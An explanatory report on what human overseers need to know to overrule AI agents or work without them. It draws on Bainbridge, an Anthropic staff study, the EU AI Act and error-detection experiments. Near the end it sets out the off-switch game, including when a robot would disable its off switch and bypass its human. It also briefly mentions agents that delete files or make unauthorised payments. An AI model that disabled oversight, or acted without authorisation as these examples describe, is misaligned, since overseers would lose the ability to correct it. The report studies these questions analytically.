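# Must people learn an AI agent's strategy to oversee it? Overruling agents that err, and working without them

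## The two arguments for learning an agent's strategy

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. It matters most with AI agents, which choose actions or recommend decisions in a task, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands or a program that ranks job applicants. Companies and lawmakers widely want a person to oversee such systems, but there is much less agreement on what that person has to know. One view is that people who use an agent must learn how it works through its task, because otherwise they cannot correct it when it errs or do the work themselves when it is unavailable.

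Software engineers face both situations. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads, changes and runs existing code to do a job an engineer describes. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed its own staff for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, one security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented but inexperienced colleague might propose. Seeing the problem took judgement and experience, and the engineer had to decide whether to accept the proposal. At 14:00 UTC on 29 September 2026, requests to Claude began to fail. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the first errors eased at 14:36, a second fault still kept many users from opening new Claude Code sessions, and most services were back by 14:59. An engineer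 halfway through a similar job would have had to write the code by hand or put it aside for up to an hour.

An agent's *strategy* is the rule, explicit or not, by which it picks its actions across situations. Claude's strategy, for example, is implicit in a trained network and was never written down. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from trial and reward, call a strategy a policy. The *overseer* is the person who can accept, stop or replace the agent's actions. To *overrule* the agent is to stop its action or replace it with one's own (many authors say "override"). An *aid* is an agent that works alongside a person.

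### The premises

The overruling argument has four premises:

1. Agents make errors that matter.
2. An overseer can tell those errors from good actions only by understanding the agent's strategy.
3. People can gain that understanding.
4. People who gain it overrule the agent better than people who do not.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise; Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list agents that silently delete files or make unauthorised payments. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, especially the word "only". The security engineer could see the danger in Claude's proposal by knowing about security, without knowing how Claude had arrived at it. If overseers can usually judge an action on its merits like this, the second premise is false, even if knowing the strategy is also useful. The premise is more plausible when the merits are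 hard to judge, because the right answer emerges only months later or because checking the work takes as long as doing it.

The third and fourth premises are empirical, and either can fail without the other. A strategy may be too intricate for anyone to learn, or people may learn it but lack the time or attention to apply it. Overruling an agent "better" means stopping its bad actions and allowing its good ones, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the agent useless.

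A recent statement of the argument is more cautious than the four premises. In the framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. They leave open what the overseer must understand. In their worked example, an AI tool looks for bleeding on head scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Much of the knowledge the radiologist brings to that job is about heads rather than the tool. In their account, whether such a person catches errors depends on the person's ability, how detectable the errors are and what interventions are available.

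Gaube and colleagues treat catching errors separately from handover, in which a person takes over because the AI has failed or has reached the edge of its competence. Handover is the business of the unavailability argument, which also has four premises:

1. Agents are sometimes unavailable.
2. The work must then go on, and there is no substitute for the agent.
3. People who relied on the agent then do worse.
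4. Learning the agent's strategy, rather than ordinary practice at the task, prevents this.

The September outage is enough to establish the first. It also shows how easily the second can fail, since most code can wait an hour. During an earlier outage, on 24 February 2026, the startup founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%, and said he had not typed a line of code in two months. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* collected this and similar posts. They are anecdotes, but they suggest how far some people already relied on AI to write their code.

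The third premise needs a baseline. *Unaided performance* is how well a person does the task with no AI available, and the fair comparison is with similar people who never came to rely on the agent. Comparing a person's work with and without the agent is not enough, because anyone gets less done after losing a good tool, even if the tool has not harmed them. People who relied on the agent may do worse unaided through *deskilling*, the loss through disuse of a skill they once had, or because the agent was there from the start and they never acquired the skill. Restoring an old skill and building a new one may call for different training.

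The fourth premise is the odd one. To take over from an agent, a person needs a method that works, but it need not be the agent's. For example, a pilot who wants to stay able to land by hand could study how the autopilot computes its corrections or practise landings, and most people would recommend practising landings. To overrule an agent, a person has to know when it is wrong. Someone could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so evidence for one argument does not automatically support the other.

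### Bainbridge's ironies

Both worries go back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial control rooms. It considers plants where automatic equipment runs the process and a human operator stays on for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw an irony in how such jobs come about. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, then leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the equipment and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

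Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an automated process lose the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when asked to take over, at a time when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, which they need to work out responses to unfamiliar faults. They acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge expected them to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to understand what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that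 understanding, but an emergency does not allow that time.

She also anticipated much of the present debate. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge argued that people are also poorly suited to monitoring. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is a more serious problem, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". When decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than the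 operator could and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted.

Here Bainbridge comes close to the overruling argument. She wrote that if operators must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, and decide at a rate they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its reasoning to find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge thus accepted something like the second premise for detailed checking, but her remedy was to make designers choose a strategy that people can follow.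 She did not suggest that operators could learn whatever strategy the designers built, as the third premise requires.

For lost skill she recommended practice, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impossible, time on a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems, which give operators the least to do, may need the greatest spending on training. All the knowledge she wanted operators to keep was about the plant. The founding text therefore counts against the fourth premise of the unavailability argument, that learning the agent's strategy does what ordinary practice cannot.

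She also limited the second premise. A plant that can be shut down simply and cheaply should shut itself down. The hard cases are those like an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to stabilise.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from cases she knew, and ran no experiment for the paper. In one case, managers had to be present on a plant's night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Unlike present agents, the machines she wrote about followed rules that engineers had specified, so an operator had at least a written strategy to learn.

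### The paradox of supervision

Four decades later, Anthropic's researchers found much the same worry among their colleagues. They call it the "paradox of supervision": using Claude effectively requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. One employee worried about losing skills mostly because it could make their use of AI less safe, and much less because it could make it harder to work independently.

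The study combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year before, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The transcripts show people giving Claude more autonomy. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose on average from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, then using it for the daily commute and taking whatever turn it suggested.

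Staff also described how the loss might come about. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, and builds up a picture of the whole system along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer doesn't form that picture. This is Bainbridge's mechanism again, and the missing knowledge is again about the system the agent works on. Some engineers guard against the loss through ordinary practice, occasionally doing a task without Claude even when they know it would succeed.

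The study is weak evidence that skills are declining. The researchers relied on their colleagues' impressions of themselves. They did not test what those colleagues could still do without Claude, or plant errors in its code to see who would catch them. The impressions also conflicted. One engineer was sure of losing skills but did not mind, believing they could come back if needed. Another thought AI had sped up learning. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will return to how it was. Such impressions can be wrong. As Anthropic acknowledges, the research nonprofit METR found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI sped them up.

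The sample is another reason for doubt. Sixty-eight responses came from open posts on the company's internal channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who replied, so people with strong views on Claude are probably over-represented. Answers were not anonymous, and all the respondents work for the company that sells Claude. The transcripts don't depend on what people remember or are willing to say, but they measure delegation and don't test skill. They also predate the stronger models that have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The paradox is best read as a hypothesis from people who know the work first-hand. Even if it is right, it implies only that a supervisor needs coding skill, and an engineer could be very good at coding without knowing how Claude chooses its next step.

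### What European law requires

The European Union has written the concern about overruling into law. Its AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 covers human oversight. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a system must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

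- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

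A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as the face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet, and an amending law known as the AI Omnibus has delayed them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave the law final approval on 29 June 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028,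 a year later than before. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and so includes Article 14, which is in Section 2.

An overseer can know an agent's capacities and limitations without knowing its strategy. A recruiter who oversees a program that ranks job applicants might know that its rankings are unreliable for people with long career breaks, and pass those files to a colleague, without knowing how the program weighs one entry against another. Under the wording of Article 14, that could well be enough. The Article does not require overseers to predict the system's next output or reproduce its method, and it does not require the recruiter to remain able to rank applicants unaided. It requires a way to stop the system safely when it fails, but leaves the employer to decide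 who then does the work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind include little about whether overseers can realistically meet even the demands they do contain.

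## Four things an overseer can know about an agent

When people say they "understand" an agent, they can mean any of four things: they know where it goes wrong, as the recruiter does with career breaks; they can predict what it will do; they know why it does it; or they can do its job themselves. The overruling and unavailability arguments are persuasive partly because the people making them treat these four things as one.

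An invented example helps to distinguish them. A robot delivers parcels in an office building laid out as a grid of squares. Two corridors lead from the post room to the lifts. The short one has 6 squares, 2 of them beside an open staircase, and the long one has 10 squares and no stairs. The robot adds up penalty points for each route and takes the route with fewer. Every square adds 1 point, and a square beside the stairs adds 3 more, because a passer-by could knock the robot down them. The short corridor gets 6 + (2 × 3) = 12 points and the long one gets 10, so the robot rightly goes the long way. A wet square should add 4 more points, because the robot's wheels slip, but the robot cannot distinguish wet floor from dry with its camera.

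| Floor | Short corridor: robot's cost / real cost | Long corridor: robot's cost / real cost | Robot takes | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 12 / 12 | 10 / 10 | Long | Long |
| Two wet squares in the long corridor | 12 / 12 | 10 / 18 | Long | Short |
| Two wet squares in each corridor | 12 / 20 | 10 / 18 | Long | Long |

The robot gets the cost wrong whenever the floor is wet, but it takes the wrong route only in the middle case.

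### Definitions and tests

*Prediction* is the ability to say what the agent will do in a given situation. To test it, a researcher shows people a situation, asks what the agent will do next and compares their answers with what it does. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) used a simulated agent that had to reach a green square without touching certain coloured shapes, and asked people whether it would go up or down. Of those who saw only what it did each time, with no explanation, 55% got both scored questions right. The delivery robot is easier to predict. Anyone who has watched it for a week can say that it will go the long way.

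*Knowing the reasons* means knowing which goals and which features of the situation produce the agent's choice. Researchers can test this by asking people to write down the agent's rules, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would make it act differently. Someone who knows the robot's reasons can predict that it would take the short corridor if the staircase were boxed in. They couldn't predict this just from watching the robot, because it would behave the same way if it were avoiding crowds.

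*Error knowledge* is knowing in which situations the agent tends to be wrong, with or without knowing why. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between an AI's right and wrong outputs its "error boundary", as opposed to its decision boundary, which separates one output from another. The test is to show people a mix of good and bad proposals, ask which to reject, and count both the bad ones they miss and the good ones they reject. For example, an office manager has some error knowledge if they have noticed that parcel deliveries go wrong on mornings when the cleaners mop the long corridor.

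*Own skill* is the ability to do the task oneself, and the test is doing it without help. A porter who has carried parcels for years has this skill, and takes the short corridor because the stairs pose little danger to a person on foot.

Three of these can be written in a notation from *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which was made for programs that sort cases into classes but also works for actions. Let *f*(*x*) be the right action in situation *x*, and *g*(*x*) the action the agent takes. Own skill is knowledge of *f*, prediction is knowledge of *g*, and error knowledge is knowing for which *x* the two differ. The paper counts knowledge of the reasons as part of knowing *g*. If there are only two possible actions, anyone who knows that the agent's choice is wrong also knows the right one. With more than two, an overseer may know that the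 robot should stop without knowing where to send it.

### What researchers measure

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make agents' strategies understandable to people. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in the field often don't test their explanations on people, and when they do, tend to ask whether the explanation seemed clear or satisfying. Such ratings don't show what people can do with an explanation, so the paper collects measures of behaviour to use alongside them.

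Gyevnar and Towers list four tasks for finding faults in an agent: predicting its next action, picking its overall goal, picking its goal for the next few steps, and identifying a change in the situation that would alter its action. In their example, a small grid world, an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. A participant might have to predict that the soldier will move north, or work out that it would attack the nearest skeleton instead if the villager stood three squares closer. For people and agents who work as a team, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well they complete the task and how often they get in each other's way. In both settings, they also suggest measuring how long people take, which is easy to record but noisy.

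Neither list includes a test of whether people can spot the agent's mistakes or do the task without it. Task completion comes closest to measuring own skill, but in Gyevnar and Towers's example, people solve chess puzzles with an agent's help. A study could therefore use every measure on both lists and still not show whether its participants could overrule the agent or replace it. The gap is smaller for programs that classify cases. Many of the 32 studies of explanations for machine-learning models that Chen and colleagues reviewed asked people whether they accepted a particular output, which tests error knowledge.

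Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, because some agents' actions are easy to guess. If researchers tested an explanation of the delivery robot's route costs by asking which way it would go, nearly everyone would answer correctly, including people who had learned nothing from the explanation.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be unreliable. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 people on agents trained to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw game positions with various kinds of explanation and were asked which goal the agent was pursuing. How well they said they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often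 they were right. When the explanation was a plain description of the agent's next move, more confident answers were less accurate.

### Having one kind without another

People can also know what an agent will do without knowing why. Those given that description of the next move picked the right goal 28.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Those who saw a video of the agent playing on from a similar position picked it 53.0% of the time. A single move reveals little, and someone who could predict whole games would probably work out the goal. But even perfect prediction can fail to reveal the agent's reasons if the situations are too alike, as with the robot that always goes the long way.

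Being able to predict an agent doesn't give an overseer error knowledge either. A weak chess player who has seen an engine answer the same opening ten times can predict its next reply without knowing whether it is good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found something similar with 1,250 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its outputs. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone in these groups saw the same predicted prices for nearly all the apartments. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each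 bathroom and didn't account for how few bedrooms there were. People who could see either formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

The researchers had made that apartment up, so it had no true selling price. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula also made worse estimates than those who didn't. Both results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

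Error knowledge can exist almost by itself. A passenger may know that a navigation app always picks the wrong lane at one junction, but not know why, and be unable to find the way without the app. Bansal and colleagues built a game around this situation. Participants watched objects pass on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's judgement or press a "compute" button that supplied the correct answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers randomly generated the rule for what counted as defective, so that nobody could do well by learning the task. Players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on small circles, and on average they got better at this as the game went on.

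The game makes overseeing an AI look a little easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who were trying but learned slowly. Also, few real overseers have a button that gives the right answer. Still, the remaining players learned when to overrule an AI without learning its strategy or how to do its job.

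Skill at the task can also mislead an overseer. The porter, who would take the short corridor on any dry day, may see the robot set off the long way and call it back, though the detour is right for a robot. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that an agent acting optimally can still confuse people who expected something else. In a subtler example from Chen and colleagues, software for spotting fake hotel reviews treats the word "Chicago" as an important clue. The clue was sound for that collection of reviews, though most readers would take it for a mistake. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews for hotels in Chicago, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood.

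### What overruling and working alone require

Usually the overseer sees a proposal before it takes effect and doesn't need to predict it. The overseer only has to know whether the proposal is wrong, which is error knowledge. Prediction matters more when the agent acts too fast to stop, for example, when someone would have to close off the wet corridor before the robot set out.

An overseer can get error knowledge by working out the right answer and comparing it with the agent's, as Anthropic's security engineer did with Claude's "dangerous" idea. Chen and colleagues separate tasks where people already know the right answer, such as sorting articles by topic, from tasks where they don't, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Seeing the agent's output is enough to spot an error in the first kind of task, but in the second, people need another source of error knowledge, and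 a record of past results is enough. Chen and colleagues suggest giving people this information directly, for example by telling them that the review software is right 90% of the time when it relies on "Chicago".

Marvin's players are a counterexample to the second premise of the overruling argument, because they learned to tell errors from good actions without understanding the strategy. But an overseer also needs a correct action to replace the wrong one, and finding one requires either the overseer's own skill or a substitute for it, like the compute button.

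Working without the agent depends more clearly on a person's own skill. Knowing that the robot fails on wet floors does not help anyone get a parcel to the lifts when the robot is out of order, and Marvin's players would have had to guess without Marvin and the button. However, a person who could predict the agent's action in every situation could do its job by imitating it. They would also copy its errors, so someone imitating the robot would push a slippery-wheeled trolley into the puddle. Even so, this possibility is the best argument that learning an agent's strategy prepares people for its absence, at least in tasks where the agent is much better than the people who use it.

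### Does error knowledge fail in new situations?

Someone who knows where an agent fails but not why may misjudge it when circumstances change. The office manager who has learned to stop the robot on mopping mornings won't stop it on the day a pipe leaks, but a colleague who knows about the camera will. Similarly, one of Marvin's players learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player made most of the wrong decisions before about the 45th round, when it became clear that colour didn't matter. Bansal and colleagues call this over-fitting. The opposite mistake, over-generalising, would be to reject every small shape.

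So the objection is right that error knowledge gathered from cases can be too narrow or too broad, but it is less clear that knowing the reasons fixes this. The colleague who knows only that the camera misses water would also stop the robot when both corridors are wet, even though the long one is then still the better route. To avoid that mistake, the colleague would need to know how the risk of slipping compares with the risk of the stairs, which is knowledge about deliveries.

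Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. People who can see an agent's output learn nothing more about whether it is right from an explanation derived only from the agent, unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the output is already the best answer the agent can give, so the explanation can't contain a better one. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and watches a program sort texts by topic. If the program highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the program connects this string of symbols with sport, but not whether it should. The result applies to explanations of single cases and doesn't rule out learning from feedback, as Marvin's players did.

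If an overseer has some knowledge of the task, an agent's reasons can help them judge its output, as the objection suggests. For example, a judge who doesn't know who will reoffend may still know that race should not count. If an explanation shows that a prediction rests on race, the judge has grounds to doubt it, even without having seen the program fail on such a case.

The judge must still notice that something is unusual. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the formula had all of the model's reasons, yet they did worse than those who didn't see it when faced with a new situation, the apartment with three bathrooms. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out that some apartments had odd layouts. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, which suggests that the formula's detail had distracted people from the apartment itself.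 Even with the note, seeing the formula gave them no clear advantage.

An overseer who doesn't know the agent's reasons can also sometimes deal with new trouble. Anyone who sees the leak and knows that the robot's wheels slip can stop the robot, without a list of past failures or any knowledge of cameras. The objection is strongest in tasks like the judge's, where people know enough to criticise a reason but not enough to check the answer.

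## When overruling an agent improves the result

An overseer who knows something about where an agent fails will still miss some errors and block some good actions. Whether the two together do better than the agent alone depends on how often the overseer makes each mistake and how good the agent is. The condition below is simple arithmetic worked out for this report, not a published result.

### The condition

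Suppose the agent picks the right action with probability *p*. Three rates describe the overseer:

- the *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of the agent's errors that the overseer overrules;
- the *false-overrule rate*, *f*, is the share of its correct actions that the overseer overrules;
- the *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of overruled errors that the overseer replaces with a correct action.

The final action can be right because the agent was right and the overseer left it alone, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*). It can also be right because the agent was wrong and the overseer noticed and found the correct action, which has probability (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r*. Joint accuracy is the sum:

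*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r*

The agent alone would score *p*. The overseer therefore loses *p*·*f* by blocking good actions and gains (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r* by repairing bad ones. Overruling helps only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

*s*·*r* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the agent is right. They are 9 to 1 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and 99 to 1 for one that is right 99% of the time.

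The table shows what happens over 1,000 actions when an overseer catches half the agent's errors (*s* = 0.5) and repairs 80% of the errors they catch (*r* = 0.8).

| Right without an overseer | False-overrule rate | Good actions lost | Errors repaired | Right with the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5% | 45 | 40 | 895 |
| 900 | 2% | 18 | 40 | 922 |
| 990 | 2% | 20 | 4 | 974 |
| 990 | 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 990 |

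With the weaker agent, a false-overrule rate of 5% gives a joint accuracy of 0.895, slightly worse than with no overseer. Of the overseer's 95 objections, 50 are justified, but 10 of those lead to another wrong action. The overseer therefore corrects 40 errors while overruling 45 correct actions. Cutting the false-overrule rate to 2% raises joint accuracy to 0.922.

The same careful overseer does harm when the agent is more reliable. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes only 10 errors in 1,000 actions, and this overseer repairs 4 of them, so blocking more than 4 of the 990 good actions (a false-overrule rate of about 0.004) makes things worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly recommends, on philosophical grounds, that people accept the advice of a demonstrably reliable AI by default and overrule it when they have evidence that it is mistaken or working outside its domain.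 By the arithmetic above, that evidence has to be stronger the more reliable the AI is.

The formula assumes that replacing a correct action always produces an error, which is true when there are only two options, such as "fake review" and "genuine review". It overstates the harm when an engineer rejects a coding agent's working function and writes a different one that also works. If half the replacements for good actions are also good, the overseer can overrule good actions twice as often before overruling stops improving the result. The formula also treats the rates as fixed, but Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that people may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare.

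### What the rates look like in practice

Researchers already measure catches and false overrules separately. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to ten datasets in which 1,229 people made over 41,000 yes-or-no judgements about topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether an offender would be rearrested.

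The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person had first chosen the other answer, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person had first been right, and people kept their answer in 80% of these. If nobody drops an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume, the catch rate is about 0.45 and the false-overrule rate about 0.18. Because there are only two answers to choose from, every catch is also a repair. The ratio of the two rates is about 2.5, below the 3.3 needed for overruling to improve accuracy, and joint accuracy is about 73.5%, compared with 77% for the AI alone. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.

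Berger and colleagues also used the data to test an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. These tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers but sided with 71% of its right ones. Across all cases, the catch rate falls to about 0.27 and the false-overrule rate to about 0.08. Joint accuracy rises to about 77%, level with the AI alone. Berger and colleagues estimate that the arrangement beats ordinary advice by about 4.5 percentage points, somewhat more than these rounded figures give. It caught fewer of the AI's errors than ordinary advice did, but was more accurate overall because it also overruled fewer of the AI's right answers, which far outnumbered the wrong ones.

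### Stopping and replacing

Counting right and wrong actions gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose instead that a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, as it might when a coding agent is about to delete a customer database and checking with someone takes a minute. Each repaired error then counts 100 times as much, so for the agent that is right 99% of the time, the highest acceptable false-overrule rate rises from about 0.004 to about 0.40. In 1,000 actions, the overseer could block 400 of the 990 good ones to prevent four errors and still break even.

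That figure still uses a repair rate of 0.8, which assumes that a caught error does its full damage whenever the overseer replaces it badly. If stopping the agent is enough to prevent the damage, the repair rate no longer matters and the limit rises further, to about 0.50.

Stopping an agent takes no skill at the task, though knowing when to stop it can take skill. The overseer stops it the same way whatever it was about to do, and the agent then does nothing. To replace the action, the overseer has to choose among all the other things the agent could do, most of which may be wrong. For example, anyone can halt the delivery robot at the start of a wet corridor, but sending it down the other corridor is a good idea only if that one is dry, or if its puddles and stairs are a smaller risk.

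Stopping an agent works less well where inaction is dangerous, as in Bainbridge's aircraft. Even where stopping is safe, someone still has to do the blocked task, such as carrying the parcel from the post room. An overseer who blocks 400 good actions in 1,000 leaves people a lot of work to do without the agent, so stopping it freely makes the unavailability argument more pressing.

Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between monitoring and intervention. Monitoring depends on whether overseers have access to signs of trouble, notice them and interpret them correctly. These factors largely determine the catch rate and the false-overrule rate. Intervention depends on whether overseers have the authority, expertise and willingness to act, and whether a suitable action is feasible in the time available. This expertise mostly affects the repair rate. Authority and willingness also affect the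 catch rate, because an overseer who spots an error but lacks the authority or willingness to stop the agent will not overrule it.

Of the four kinds of knowledge an overseer can have, error knowledge raises the catch rate and lowers the false-overrule rate. The overseer's own skill raises the repair rate, and it raises the catch rate in tasks where the overseer can work out the right answer in time. But it can also raise the false-overrule rate, as when the porter calls the robot back from its detour. Being able to predict the agent doesn't directly change any of these rates, but it gives the overseer more time.

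A porter who understands that the robot is avoiding the stairs, and why stairs are dangerous for it, will let it take the long way. Preventing such false overrules may be the strongest reason to learn an agent's strategy, because they matter more as agents improve. With the agent that is right 99% of the time, halving a false-overrule rate of 2% saves about 10 good actions in 1,000, while catching all of the agent's errors instead of half repairs only 4 more errors. But the porter could also learn to leave the robot alone by noticing that its detours turn out well. Knowing an agent's reasons can also lead overseers to catch fewer of its errors, as seems to have happened in the apartment experiments.

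### The off-switch game

So far the agent has been passive, but an agent may also be able to avoid being overruled. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when it would have a reason to. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has some action in mind, and moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch;
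- propose the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off;
- switch itself off.

Taking the action is worth some amount *U* to the human, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*, which the human knows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot assigns a 90% chance to its action being worth 10 and a 10% chance to its being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the robot waits for a rational human, who allows the good action and stops the bad one, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some chance to the action being good and some to its being bad.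 A robot uncertain about what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

The result depends on the human being fairly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, a toddler who presses the switch at random half the time reduces the value of waiting to 2, so the robot does better to act without waiting. An overseer who catches half the bad actions and blocks 5% of the good ones makes waiting worth 6.05, so the robot should wait. When the overruling condition also counts how much good or harm each action does, the robot gains from an overseer exactly when the harm the overseer prevents exceeds the good the overseer blocks.

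Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more smoothly. Their "noisily rational" human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

*σ*² × (human responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (probability of correction)

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is any decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human's decision when it is more uncertain, and little reason when it is confident and the human is erratic. A robot that is certain of *U* should wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

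Designers cannot solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is bad at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. More uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made them less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

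### Robots that disobey orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reverse the roles of the off-switch game, where the robot proposes and the human decides. At each step a human orders the robot to do something, and the robot chooses whether to obey. Both want the same result, which depends on how much the human cares about features of each action, such as speed or safety. The human knows these preferences but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot has to work out the preferences from the orders.

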